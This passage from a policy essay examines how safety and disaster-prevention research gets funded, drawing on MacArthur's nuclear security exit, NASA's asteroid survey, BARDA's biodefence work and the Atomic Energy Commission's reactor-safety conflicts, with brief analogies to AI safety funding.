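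### When the largest donor leaves

The MacArthur Foundation began working on international security in 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. It paid for research centres, think tanks and campaign groups that tried to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. From 2015 to 2020 it gave the field roughly $100 million, or about $17 million a year.

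MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45 per cent of the philanthropic money for groups working on nuclear security. All donors together gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security between 2014 and 2020, which would put MacArthur's share nearer 35 per cent. The difference may come from what each estimate counts. On either figure, these groups relied heavily on one funder, which is risky. Governments spend far more on nuclear security than donors do, but they have little reason to pay outside groups to criticise their weapons policies.

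MacArthur reviewed the programme in late 2020 and announced a few months later that it would end the programme earlier than originally planned. It offered a final three-year round of about $30 million, so its average spending fell by about 40 per cent even before it left. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that ten organisations the foundation considered essential to the field shared $12.8 million in flexible funding to keep them going while they looked for other donors. Another $12.9 million went to bringing new people into the field, questioning the theory of nuclear deterrence, and studying the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

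Some new donors did arrive, including Longview, a philanthropic adviser and grantmaker. After allowing for them, Toma (2022) forecast a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023. MacArthur had been giving $17 million a year, so Toma evidently expected other funders to cover a large part of the loss. But she warned that filling the gap wouldn't be enough, because the field had been short of money even with MacArthur's funding. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*, grantees said in early 2024 that nuclear security was having the most acute difficulties of the areas MacArthur was leaving, partly because it had so few other funders.

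By November 2024, nearly half of the ten essential organisations had found some replacement money. Most worried about whether they could carry on as before, and a couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funding. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its last grants on attracting new people, and its departure probably undid some of that work.

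The evaluation rated the support for the ten essential organisations as "good progress", which seems generous when more than half of them had found no replacement money. It was MacArthur's own evaluation, and about half of the interviews were with grantees, who had reason to speak well of their funder. MacArthur's staff still drew useful lessons. They recommended making a concrete plan for a programme's end when it starts, and coordinating with the foundations that remain.

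The Rockefeller Foundation handled its exit from molecular biology much better than MacArthur handled its exit from nuclear security. Weaver planned Rockefeller's exit himself, and by the early 1950s government agencies and companies were starting to fund the research on a larger scale. MacArthur left when no public agency or industry was ready to take over, and according to its evaluation the timing was bad because nuclear risks were rising. A longer wind-down would have helped the grantees, but groups that scrutinise government weapons programmes will probably always need private donors. The best protection for such a field, as for AI safety, is to have several large donors who are unlikely to leave at the same time.

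## When do governments pay to prevent a disaster in advance?

MacArthur's grantees were trying to prevent nuclear war, one of several disasters that society could prepare for. Protection against such disasters is a public good, so companies have little reason to pay for it. Much of the work is also too expensive for foundations, which leaves governments to fund it. But officials get little credit for this work, because voters notice its cost and don't see the disasters it prevents.

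The United States has funded preparation for both asteroid impacts and pandemics, but its support for the two diverged sharply in 2025. GAO's *NASA* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's annual audit of the space agency's major projects, reports that the White House's 2026 budget request proposed cancelling 19 of the 36 projects. The request kept the telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. About two months later, the health department began to wind down mRNA vaccine development under BARDA, its agency for emergency medicines.

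### The search for asteroids

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 50 million kilometres of the Earth's orbit. They attracted much more attention after 1980, when Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1989 an asteroid passed close to the Earth, and the next year Congress told NASA to study how to find such objects. The resulting Spaceguard report of 1992 recommended a systematic search with telescopes.

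In July 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and Congress asked for a programme to find objects at least 1 km across, which could cause damage worldwide. NASA began one in 1998, aiming to find 90 per cent of these objects within ten years. For the next 12 years it spent only $3 million to $5 million a year on the search and related work, about a third of what its headquarters spent on staff travel.

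In 2005 Congress set NASA the much harder target of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. One of these could devastate a region, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* puts their number at around 25,000. They are much fainter than the largest asteroids, so finding them takes better telescopes.

NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General, estimates that astronomers had found 24 per cent of these objects by September 2014 and 45 per cent by April 2025. The auditors concluded that NASA had never funded the search well enough to meet the target.

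The table shows NASA's funding for what it calls planetary defence in selected fiscal years. It combines actual budgets with requests and plans, so small differences mean little. The figures from 2026 onwards come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | Spending |
| 2011 | 20.4 | Request |
| 2014 | 40 | Request |
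| 2019 | 150 | Budget |
| 2023 | 135.5 | Budget |
| 2026 | 304.2 | Request |
| 2027 | 346.3 | Plan |
| 2028 | 81.0 | Plan |

### Why the money came late

Close approaches and impacts persuaded Congress to pass laws, but the laws brought little money. Three years after the 2005 target, NASA was still spending about as much on asteroids as it had in 1998. That spending grew only when asteroids became useful to a larger part of the agency.

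In 2009 a committee reviewing human spaceflight for the Obama administration suggested sending astronauts to a near-Earth asteroid. In its budget request for 2011, NASA cancelled its plan to return to the Moon and asked for five times as much money for the asteroid search, partly because the search could find asteroids for astronauts to visit. In its request for 2014, it doubled that amount. NASA now wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, and had to find a suitable one first.

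In February 2013, shortly before NASA published the 2014 request, an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The explosion may have made Congress more willing to approve the increase. But NASA justified the increase with its plans for astronauts, and the previous large increase came without any such event.

Local interests helped too. In 2017 Congress began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) before NASA had asked for the money. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland wanted to build the spacecraft and had no other planetary missions in preparation, so Maryland's members of Congress probably wanted to protect jobs there. In 2022 NASA crashed DART into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

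The laws and the events behind them may still have helped. NASA created an office for planetary defence in 2016 and gave the subject its own budget line in 2019. Both steps would have been harder to justify if Congress hadn't made planetary defence one of the agency's duties. The timing suggests that a legal duty was not enough to bring in money, but we don't know what NASA would have done without one.

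### NEO Surveyor

Most of the recent money is for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat instead of the sunlight they reflect. It will be able to find dark asteroids and those approaching from near the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't see them.

The project struggled for years to get approved. Its scientists entered an earlier version in a NASA competition for planetary science missions, where it reached the final stage but never won. The judges were looking for the best science, but the telescope was mainly a public safety project, meant to find hazards. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites several groups of scientists who thought such contests put planetary defence at a disadvantage. The bias against novelty found in grant reviews can't explain why it lost, since nobody doubted that an infrared telescope would work.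 The separate budget line solved the problem because planetary defence no longer had to compete with missions to Venus or Saturn.

After NASA took on the project, it provided less money than the work needed. NASA projected that the telescope would need $174.2 million for 2023 but gave it $90 million. In 2021 NASA had expected the mission to cost up to $991 million and launch in 2026. By November 2022 the estimate was nearly $1.6 billion, with a launch by June 2028. Renegotiating contracts after the delay added $136 million. The NASA Office of Inspector General blames the whole increase on a lack of funding, but some of it may reflect a more accurate estimate, because engineers hadn't finished the preliminary design in 2021.

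In July 2026 GAO reported that NEO Surveyor was still within the budget and schedule set in 2022, but the project had low cash reserves, and problems with its detectors and a new test chamber had used up some of the spare time in its schedule. Engineers had also found that they might need three observations instead of two to track each object well enough. In October NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. Universe Today gives a planned launch date of September 2027, nine months before the official deadline.

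Congress has become more willing than the White House to fund the telescope. It provided $300 million for 2026, while the White House had requested $266.3 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* by The Planetary Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for space exploration. For 2027, the House committee in charge of NASA's budget wants to spend at least $283.7 million on the telescope (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

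NASA could in principle reach its target without the NEO Surveyor telescope, but it would take much longer. Astronomers found about 400 new objects of at least 140 metres in 2024. If there are 25,000 in total, going from 45 to 90 per cent means finding another 11,250, which would take 28 years at that rate. It would probably take longer still, because the remaining objects are harder to see. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should speed up the search from the ground. NASA expects to reach the target within 10 to 12 years of NEO Surveyor starting operation.

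### Is the telescope worth its cost?

The spending can be compared with a rough estimate of the expected loss from impacts. This estimate assumes that an object at least 140 metres across hits the Earth once every 20,000 years on average, and that an average impact kills 100,000 people. Most objects would land in the sea or in empty country, but a few would hit densely populated areas. If each life is worth $10 million and we ignore damage to property, an average impact costs $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $50 million a year.

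Astronomers have found 45 per cent of these objects. If none of those is on course to hit Earth, the other 55 per cent account for an expected loss of $27.5 million a year. NASA's request for 2026 was about 11 times that amount. In 2008, when astronomers had found far fewer of them, NASA was spending less than a tenth of the expected yearly loss.

A survey is useful for much longer than a year, so comparing the current budget with a single year's expected loss makes it look too high. Astronomers can predict most asteroids' orbits for about a century. The search has found 45 per cent of its target objects, and the goal is 90 per cent. The chance that one of the objects still to be found in reaching that goal will hit Earth within 100 years is 0.45 × 100/20,000, or about 0.23 per cent. If an impact caused a loss of $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $2.25 billion. NEO Surveyor costs about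 $1.6 billion, so it would pay for itself if early warning allowed governments to prevent 71 per cent of that expected loss by deflecting the asteroid or evacuating people.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of deaths.

| Average deaths per impact | Expected loss over a century | Share that governments must prevent to cover the telescope's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $225 million | More than 100%, so it can't pay for itself |
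| 100,000 | $2.25 billion | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | $22.5 billion | 7% |

The calculation makes NEO Surveyor look better than it is by leaving out the cost of a deflection mission and counting objects that telescopes on the ground would eventually have found. It also leaves out property damage, economic growth and the few undiscovered objects larger than 1 km, and including these would strengthen the case for the telescope. The telescope seems a reasonable purchase, but a sensible government could have declined to buy it. Other features of the problem probably made it easier to fund.

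### What made asteroids easier to fund

Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many remain. Congress could therefore write a target into law, and auditors could tell it exactly how far behind NASA was. The NASA Office of Inspector General cited the 90 per cent target as a good example of a measurable goal, while some of NASA's other planetary defence goals, such as increasing its contributions to international cooperation, are too vague to measure this way. Missing the deadline also seems to have helped the telescope, because Congress responded in 2022 by telling NASA to prioritise it and to report every year until NASA reached 90 per cent.

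The asteroid programme was cheap. The first survey cost $4 million a year, too little for anyone to bother opposing, and it produced the experts and data that later justified a larger programme. Even NEO Surveyor costs less than half as much as several of NASA's other large projects. The low cost also explains why the programme could survive for so long without strong support.

NASA already had engineers, contractors and supporters in Congress, so planetary defence didn't need a new agency. The drawback was that NASA gave exploration a much higher priority. In May 2025 its planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant in charge, with help from a contractor. NASA's managers had failed to act on two internal reviews that found problems with how the office was organised.

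Near misses kept asteroids in the news, and nearly everyone can understand the danger. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Such public support makes funding for this work hard to cancel, although it helped little in getting the work funded initially.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. The attack came weeks after the hijackings of 11 September, and the US government quickly began spending far more on biodefence (protection against biological weapons).

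Companies had little reason to develop new anthrax or smallpox treatments, because the government was the only likely buyer and might never place an order. Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy them. Congress hoped that promising a market in advance would persuade companies to invest their own money.

A promise to buy the finished product doesn't help a company that runs out of money while it is still testing, so in 2006 Congress created BARDA to pay for the later stages of development. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* (Johnson, White and Disbrow, 2022) reports that for every dollar spent on discovering a product and testing it in the first small human trials, developers typically need another $11.50 to get it through larger trials and on to the market.

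By 2022 BARDA had supported products that received 64 approvals, licences or clearances from US regulators. When a new Ebola outbreak began, it had licensed products ready to ship. Johnson and Disbrow worked for BARDA and White worked for a consulting firm, so they had reason to present BARDA's record favourably, and a count of approvals doesn't show how many of the products anyone will ever need. Still, companies would have been unlikely to develop these products on their own.

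BioShield was best suited to threats that officials could list in advance. Anthrax and smallpox are known diseases, so the government could decide how many doses it wanted and buy them, much as NASA could decide how many asteroids to find. A new virus is harder to plan for because nobody can order a vaccine against it until it appears.

### What happened after SARS

SARS, a disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people, most of them in 2003. Health authorities stopped it by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Scientists had begun to develop vaccines, but containing the disease removed the most obvious reason to finish one. It also made a vaccine harder to test, because researchers usually have to show that a vaccine works by giving it to thousands of people who might otherwise catch the disease.

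Before 2020, no vaccine against SARS or any other betacoronavirus, the group that includes the Covid virus, got past early human trials, according to Johnson and colleagues. These trials (Phases 1 and 2a) test a vaccine's safety and the body's response to it in small numbers of people. The candidates therefore stopped at about the point where development becomes much more expensive, even though a related virus, MERS, appeared in 2012 and continued to infect people.

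Private investors were sensible to stay away from a vaccine with no customers, but it is less clear that governments were. Larger trials of any coronavirus vaccine would have given regulators and manufacturers useful experience, although the SARS and Covid viruses differ enough that a SARS vaccine might not have protected anyone against Covid. Scientists produced Covid vaccines in less than a year, but having them even one month sooner would have mattered in 2020, when thousands of people were dying every day. Johnson and colleagues argue that having candidates further along in development is one of the main ways to respond faster next time.

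### The boom and bust after Covid

In February 2020, BARDA redirected its existing partnerships with Moderna, for vaccines, and Regeneron, for antibody treatments, to Covid. Regulators authorised both companies' products for emergency use within 12 months. Until then, the fastest vaccine development on record had taken four years. The modest spending in the years before the pandemic had clearly been useful, but a shortage of money delayed the start of some projects even during the emergency.

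After the pandemic began, BARDA spent about 12 times as much on developing mRNA vaccines in just over two years as it had in all the years before. It supported more than 130 Covid partnerships, including work on four vaccines and 29 diagnostic tests, and companies delivered more than 900 million vaccine doses.

Support began to weaken while the virus was still spreading. By 2022 demand for vaccines had fallen, and Johnson and colleagues warned that the government lacked the money to maintain the factories it had helped to expand. The 2025 cuts to BARDA's mRNA projects reflected the usual loss of interest after a crisis, but political hostility to the vaccines also played a large part. Opponents can more easily attack a programme whose budget depends on public alarm once that alarm has passed.

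Planetary defence has not yet gone through such a cycle. Its budget rose gradually over 15 years without a major disaster, and Congress increased NEO Surveyor's funding in 2026 without a new scare to prompt it. The asteroid 2024 YR4 did make headlines in early 2025, when its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose above 1 per cent, but further observations soon made an impact that year look extremely unlikely.

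### Why pandemics are harder

Unlike asteroids, viruses can evolve to evade our defenses. During the Covid pandemic, several antibody treatments became much less effective against new variants, and doctors had to rely more on antiviral pills. Researchers also can't list every future threat. Johnson and colleagues count 26 families of viruses that could cause a pandemic, many of which have no licensed vaccine or treatment. Money is not always enough to produce a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV after decades of work and billions of dollars.

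The US government did try to set measurable targets in its pandemic plan, which called for a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat, enough doses for the US population within 130 days and enough for the world within 200. Nobody can fully check progress towards these targets until another pandemic begins, even though they look as precise as the asteroid target. Officials can run exercises and measure how quickly a factory makes a trial batch, but they can't give Congress a percentage for how prepared the country is.

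Pandemic preparedness also needs permanent upkeep. Between emergencies, a factory still needs trained staff and production processes that regulators have recently inspected. Stockpiled medicines expire. Each new licensed product adds to these costs, which can leave an agency with a fixed budget less money for other work.

Suppose an agency has $1 billion a year, and each product costs $50 million a year to keep available. With four products, it has $800 million left for developing new ones. With 16, it has $200 million, and with 20, nothing. Congress would then see an agency that spends its whole budget without developing anything new, although the country would be much better protected than before.

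Influenza is a partial exception because people buy flu vaccines every year. Manufacturers keep their factories running, and regulators know how to judge a new version of the vaccine. When a new strain caused a pandemic in 2009, vaccine distribution began less than six months after scientists sequenced the virus. Johnson and colleagues suggest developing products against other viruses that cause disease now and could also cause a pandemic. Such products would have regular customers, and people would see the benefits between emergencies.

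When preventive measures are rarely used, their success is almost impossible to see. If doctors stop an outbreak early, critics can say it was never dangerous. A government that neglects preparedness may also go years without suffering any harm, so its choice looks wise until the next pandemic. Asteroid surveys have part of the same problem, since finding every large object will most likely show that none will hit us soon, but astronomers can at least publish the catalogue as evidence of their work.

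Planetary defence may soon have more trouble of this kind. Under NASA's plans, its planetary defence budget will fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, when most of the work on the NEO Surveyor space telescope will be over. Ground telescopes will still have to follow up its discoveries, and the instruments NASA uses for its surveys are more than 21 years old on average. The giant Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which astronomers used to measure asteroids by radar, collapsed in 2020 after inadequate maintenance. Congress has shown it will pay for a new spacecraft with a clear goal, but it may be less willing to replace old cameras and train new observers.

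## Who pays for safety research when the funder also promotes the technology?

When a government develops a hazardous technology, the officials who pay for safety research may also run the programme that would suffer if the research found a problem. The United States has handled this conflict in several ways. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for both reactor development and reactor safety research until Congress abolished it and created a separate regulator. The Human Genome Project reserved a fixed share of its budget for ethical, legal and social research. The National Nanotechnology Initiative paid for research on risks without reserving a fixed share for it.

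### How a reactor loses its cooling

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. These duties conflicted most seriously over the loss-of-coolant accident. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a mid-1970s account sympathetic to the agency's critics, explains the danger.

A large reactor of that period held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal tubes called fuel rods. Water flowing between the rods kept the metal at about 600°F (315°C) and carried away heat to make electricity. If a large pipe broke, the water would escape. The chain reaction would stop without water to slow the neutrons, but the radioactive material in the fuel would keep producing enough heat to melt it. An emergency core cooling system therefore had to refill the reactor within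 a minute or so. If it failed, the core would begin to melt within minutes and could melt through its steel vessel within an hour.

The AEC had long relied on the containment building around the reactor to hold in radioactivity if everything else failed. Utilities then began to order much larger reactors. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, writes that AEC experts had realised by 1966 that a melting core might break through the building. From then on, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested in realistic conditions.

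An accident in October 1966 illustrated why testing mattered. Two pieces of zirconium broke loose inside the small Fermi reactor and blocked the flow of coolant, and two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies partly melted. Engineers had installed the pieces as a safety measure, to spread out molten fuel in an accident.

That autumn the AEC set up a task force on emergency cooling. Half of its 12 members came from industry, and its chairman, William Ergen, warned that this might make its report too optimistic. In the report, published in 1967, the task force expressed confidence in existing cooling systems but admitted that the containment might not survive if they failed. The AEC left this risk out of its press release and withdrew the report's official number, which made the report harder to obtain.

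### Delays at the LOFT test reactor

The AEC hoped to settle the question with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho. Engineers would break one of its pipes to see whether the emergency cooling worked. In 1967 the contractor, the Phillips Petroleum Company, expected to run the first tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but those tests did not begin until the end of 1978.

Several things went wrong with LOFT, a test reactor designed to show what happens when a reactor loses its coolant and nothing intervenes. In 1967 the AEC decided to use it to test emergency cooling instead, and the redesign nearly stopped construction for two years. Phillips also managed the project badly and failed to recruit enough good engineers. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, then insisted on quality standards like those for commercial plants. Phillips objected that a reactor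 built to have an accident did not need them.

Shaw's division controlled the money for both safety research and new reactors. His superiors and the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses. When the White House budget office refused a large increase in safety spending, Shaw cut research on ordinary water-cooled reactors to pay for research on breeder safety. According to Walker, the AEC spent about $23 million a year on water-cooled reactor safety from 1968 to 1971, down from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s, even though utilities were building dozens of these reactors.

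Walker thinks tight budgets may not have been the main reason for LOFT's delays, but they clearly forced the AEC to suspend or abandon other tests. When the agency asked for more money, budget officials wanted to know why it needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC replied that researchers still had to settle many questions before most of the plants under construction could operate. It could hardly have argued more forcefully without casting doubt on reactors it had already approved.

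The reactor manufacturers were unwilling to make up the shortfall. They spent money on designing their own safety systems, but thought the accidents the AEC wanted to study were too unlikely to matter. They also seemed to feel that the AEC should pay for the research, since it and its advisers had raised the questions. They may have sincerely believed the risk was low, but they also stood to lose money if a test showed that they had to redesign their reactors.

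The AEC's own advisory committee on reactor safety had no such reason to play down the danger. For years it had pressed for more research on what happens after a core melts, and for designs that could survive a meltdown without emergency cooling. The AEC's regulatory staff also wanted a study of such designs, but Shaw and his staff ignored the request. Neither the advisory committee nor the regulatory staff had a research budget large enough to pay for the work itself.

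### The tests that failed

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small experiments to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let its water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the broken pipe. The computer programs engineers used to model emergency cooling had not predicted this.

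The model was a poor copy of a commercial reactor. Its core was nine inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core. The failure was therefore weak evidence that a real system would fail, but good evidence that the programs were unreliable. This was a serious problem because the AEC had few realistic tests to check them against.

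Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee added to the doubts. Manufacturers claimed that the metal casing of the fuel rods would hold up at temperatures below 2,700°F (1,480°C). The Oak Ridge researchers found that the casing could become brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. If the casing shattered and the core collapsed, water could no longer flow between the rods.

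Stephen Hanauer, who led an AEC review of the problem, then found that the agency had little capacity to investigate it. The Idaho staff had taken the test model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the 12 researchers doing supporting work for LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

The AEC kept the Idaho results quiet at first, even from Congress. After they became public in May 1971, the budget office offered an extra $2 million for research, far less than the $30 million to $40 million that an AEC manager thought necessary. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling that required the fuel casing to stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident. Walker concludes that the AEC acted quickly mainly to calm the public and avoid delays in licensing.

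The same month, the AEC stopped paying for Oak Ridge's experiments on how fuel rods fail. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, wrote that he and his colleagues were "astounded", since nobody really knew what would happen inside a reactor that lost its coolant.

### The core cooling hearings

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, challenged the interim rules at licensing hearings for individual reactors. In December 1971, the board considering the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York said it had serious questions about the rules. The AEC opened national hearings in January 1972 to stop the same argument from recurring at every plant.

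The group's two main representatives were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate. Neither was an expert on reactors, but the AEC's own researchers had explained the data and their doubts to them. Environmental groups then threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and the AEC released internal memos that showed how many of its staff were uneasy.

In one of these memos, written before the interim rules came out, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff warned that nobody could predict emergency cooling performance well enough to license reactors on that basis. Colmar later called the interim rules "a triumph of hope over reason". The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in early January 1972, weeks before the hearings began.

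Norman Lauben, another member of the regulatory staff who had helped write the rules, testified that one of the quantities in the computer programs might be 20 per cent lower than the AEC assumed, and that if so, some approved systems might not prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had stopped, submitted mild written testimony but was much more critical in person. When asked who shared his concerns, he read out 28 names from the AEC and its laboratories. Curtis Haire, who managed reactor safety research in Idaho, said Shaw's division had made his laboratory remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests might mean for real reactors. He believed the division wanted to avoid questions from the public. Shaw accepted the word "censoring",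 though he argued that reports should contain facts, not speculation. Haire later lost his post and moved to another job, and officials denied this was punishment.

Weinberg, who still directed Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. He also complained that the AEC had not properly involved its laboratories in writing the rules. The only way he could protect staff who had displeased Shaw was to move them to parts of the laboratory that Shaw did not control.

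The hearings had little immediate effect on licensing. In autumn 1972, before they ended, the AEC told its local boards to set the cooling question aside and proceed with 17 new plants. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were only slightly stricter than the interim ones. All the large manufacturers except General Electric had asked for weaker rules. Ford and Kendall thought the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all.

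The hearings probably had more effect on who controlled the research. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who became chairman of the AEC in early 1973, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw that May. Shaw resigned a few weeks later, and the trade press reported that safety researchers in Idaho were celebrating.

Walker points out that the public debate neglected some evidence in the AEC's favour, including successful tests and improvements in cooling systems since 1966. Later research also showed that the technical problems could be solved. The critics may therefore have overestimated the danger, but they were right that the AEC had allowed its safety research to fall far behind reactor construction.

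### Safety research after the split

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and reactor development to an energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. According to the NRC, Congress also required the new regulator to have a research office, to give it "an independent capability" for analysing safety.

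The table shows how the office's budget changed, based on the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. The figures in 1985 dollars are estimates using that source's price adjustments for electric utilities' research, with a small further adjustment for 1986.

| Fiscal year | NRC research budget | In 1985 dollars | Idaho's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | about $98 million | about 40% |
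| 1981 | $209 million | about $255 million | 39% |
| 1986 (planned) | $108 million | about $105 million | less than 18% |

The budget increased greatly after the split, but by 1986 it bought hardly more research than it had in 1975. The figures for these three years don't show how much of the increase came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

LOFT was the most expensive part of the programme for most of this period. Its first nuclear test, on 9 December 1978, simulated a complete break in a large pipe. Idaho National Engineering Lab's *Quick look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L2-2* states that the test met all its objectives. According to the NRC, most of the computer programs had predicted a higher peak temperature in the fuel casing for the second test than the instruments measured. This was reassuring, although LOFT produced only 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth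 as much as a large commercial reactor. The tests came too late to guide the design of the many reactors utilities had already built.

In the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments turned down the emergency cooling. LOFT had been preparing for a different kind of accident, in which a large pipe breaks. About half of the core melted, though the NRC says no major release of dangerous radiation occurred. The AEC and its critics had spent years arguing about whether the cooling system would work, and had given much less attention to whether operators would interfere with it.

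Researchers then studied more complicated accidents, the behaviour of melted cores, and the strength of containment buildings. INL's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* reports that LOFT ran 38 accident scenarios between 1978 and 1985, including a simulation of Three Mile Island, and finished by deliberately melting a bundle of fuel. This was close to what engineers had first planned for LOFT in the 1960s.

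The closure of LOFT explains much of the fall in the NRC's research budget. Between 1981 and 1986, Idaho's contracts shrank by more than $60 million, about three-fifths of the total cut. But the NRC also ended its research on advanced reactors and reduced its work on nuclear waste and the health effects of radiation. In 2000 the NRC's chairman said that several years of budget cuts had hit the research office particularly hard.

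Industry had little reason to replace the lost money. The National Academies observe that reactor makers could not expect to profit much from safety research when their prospects were poor. Most utilities were too small to pay for large studies, and state regulators sometimes limited how much utilities could raise from customers for their joint research institute. The institute spent about $65 million on nuclear research in 1985, only about a third of it on safety.

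The NRC also made poor use of the research it paid for. The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* found that the agency's regulators had little interest in the research office's work. The office wrote letters to explain its results, but the regulators apparently did not read them or did not find them useful. The office's long-range plans mostly described projects already under way. In 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island, it was funding almost no research on how operators behave and make mistakes.

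This assessment recommended that researchers and regulators meet at least once a week. Its committee declined to say how large the research budget should be, because it thought the NRC had to fix its management first. Shaw had suppressed safety research partly because its results could disrupt licensing. Under the NRC, researchers were freer to report problems but had more trouble getting anyone to act on them.

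### Research on ethics and nanotechnology

The leaders of the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, wanted to map human genes as quickly as possible, but they knew that employers and insurers might misuse the results. So they reserved 3 per cent of the project's budget for ethical, legal and social research, and NIH later raised its share to 5 per cent.

The money paid for studies of genetic privacy, discrimination, consent and the use of genetic tests. It also helped create a community of researchers working on these questions, much as foundations had done for bioethics. Having a fixed share of the budget gave them some protection, since project managers could not easily move the money to sequencing when costs rose.

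Critics complained that this research was detached from policy. Academic grants funded most of it, and a scholar who found a serious gap in the law could publish an article but had no official channel for getting the government to act. In 2008 Congress did ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. The research probably helped inform that debate, but patients' groups and scientists also campaigned for the law, so it is hard to say how much difference the set-aside made.

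The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research on very small structures and materials across many US agencies, reserved no fixed share of its funding for studying risks to health and the environment. Each agency decided how much to spend from its own budget, and the total came to a few per cent of the initiative's funding. This was more flexible than a set-aside, but nobody was clearly responsible if the agencies together spent too little.

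In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised the government's plan for research on the risks of nanotechnology. It found that the plan was largely a list of existing projects and lacked clear goals. The government had also counted projects as risk research when their main purpose was something else, such as developing medical uses. Spending on risk research was especially hard to measure in this field because people disagreed about what counted as nanotechnology. The government published a new strategy in 2011.

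### When a fixed percentage falls behind

If a government reserves a fixed share of a technology programme's budget for safety research, that funding grows with the budget, but the need for it may grow faster. Suppose the share is 5 per cent and each product on the market needs $1 million of tests a year. As the technology improves, products become cheaper to develop, and their number triples each time the budget doubles, so testing costs triple while safety funding doubles.

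| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme budget | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| Safety set-aside (5%) | $10 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Products on the market | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Tests needed | $10 million | $30 million | $90 million |
| Share of tests funded | 100% | 67% | 44% |
| Set-aside needed to fund every test | 5% | 7.5% | 11.25% |

Safety spending quadruples in eight years, and officials can truthfully say they have kept their promise. But by year 9, more than half of the necessary tests have no funding.

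The shortfall gets worse if the government decides the technology is mature and cuts the programme to $100 million. The set-aside then falls to $5 million, while the 90 products are still on the market. The AEC faced a similar problem in the late 1960s, when it was shifting its attention to breeder reactors just as utilities were building many water-cooled ones. An AI company that promises a fixed share of its resources to safety could have the same problem if the capability or use of its systems grows faster than its budget.

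A levy on each product in use would match the need for safety research more closely than a share of the development budget would. But a levy would be harder to set up before there were any products to tax, which is when safety research can most easily influence a design. A government could start by setting aside a share of the development budget and add a levy later, and have someone outside the programme regularly estimate how much safety research is needed.

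### Independence, access and relabelling

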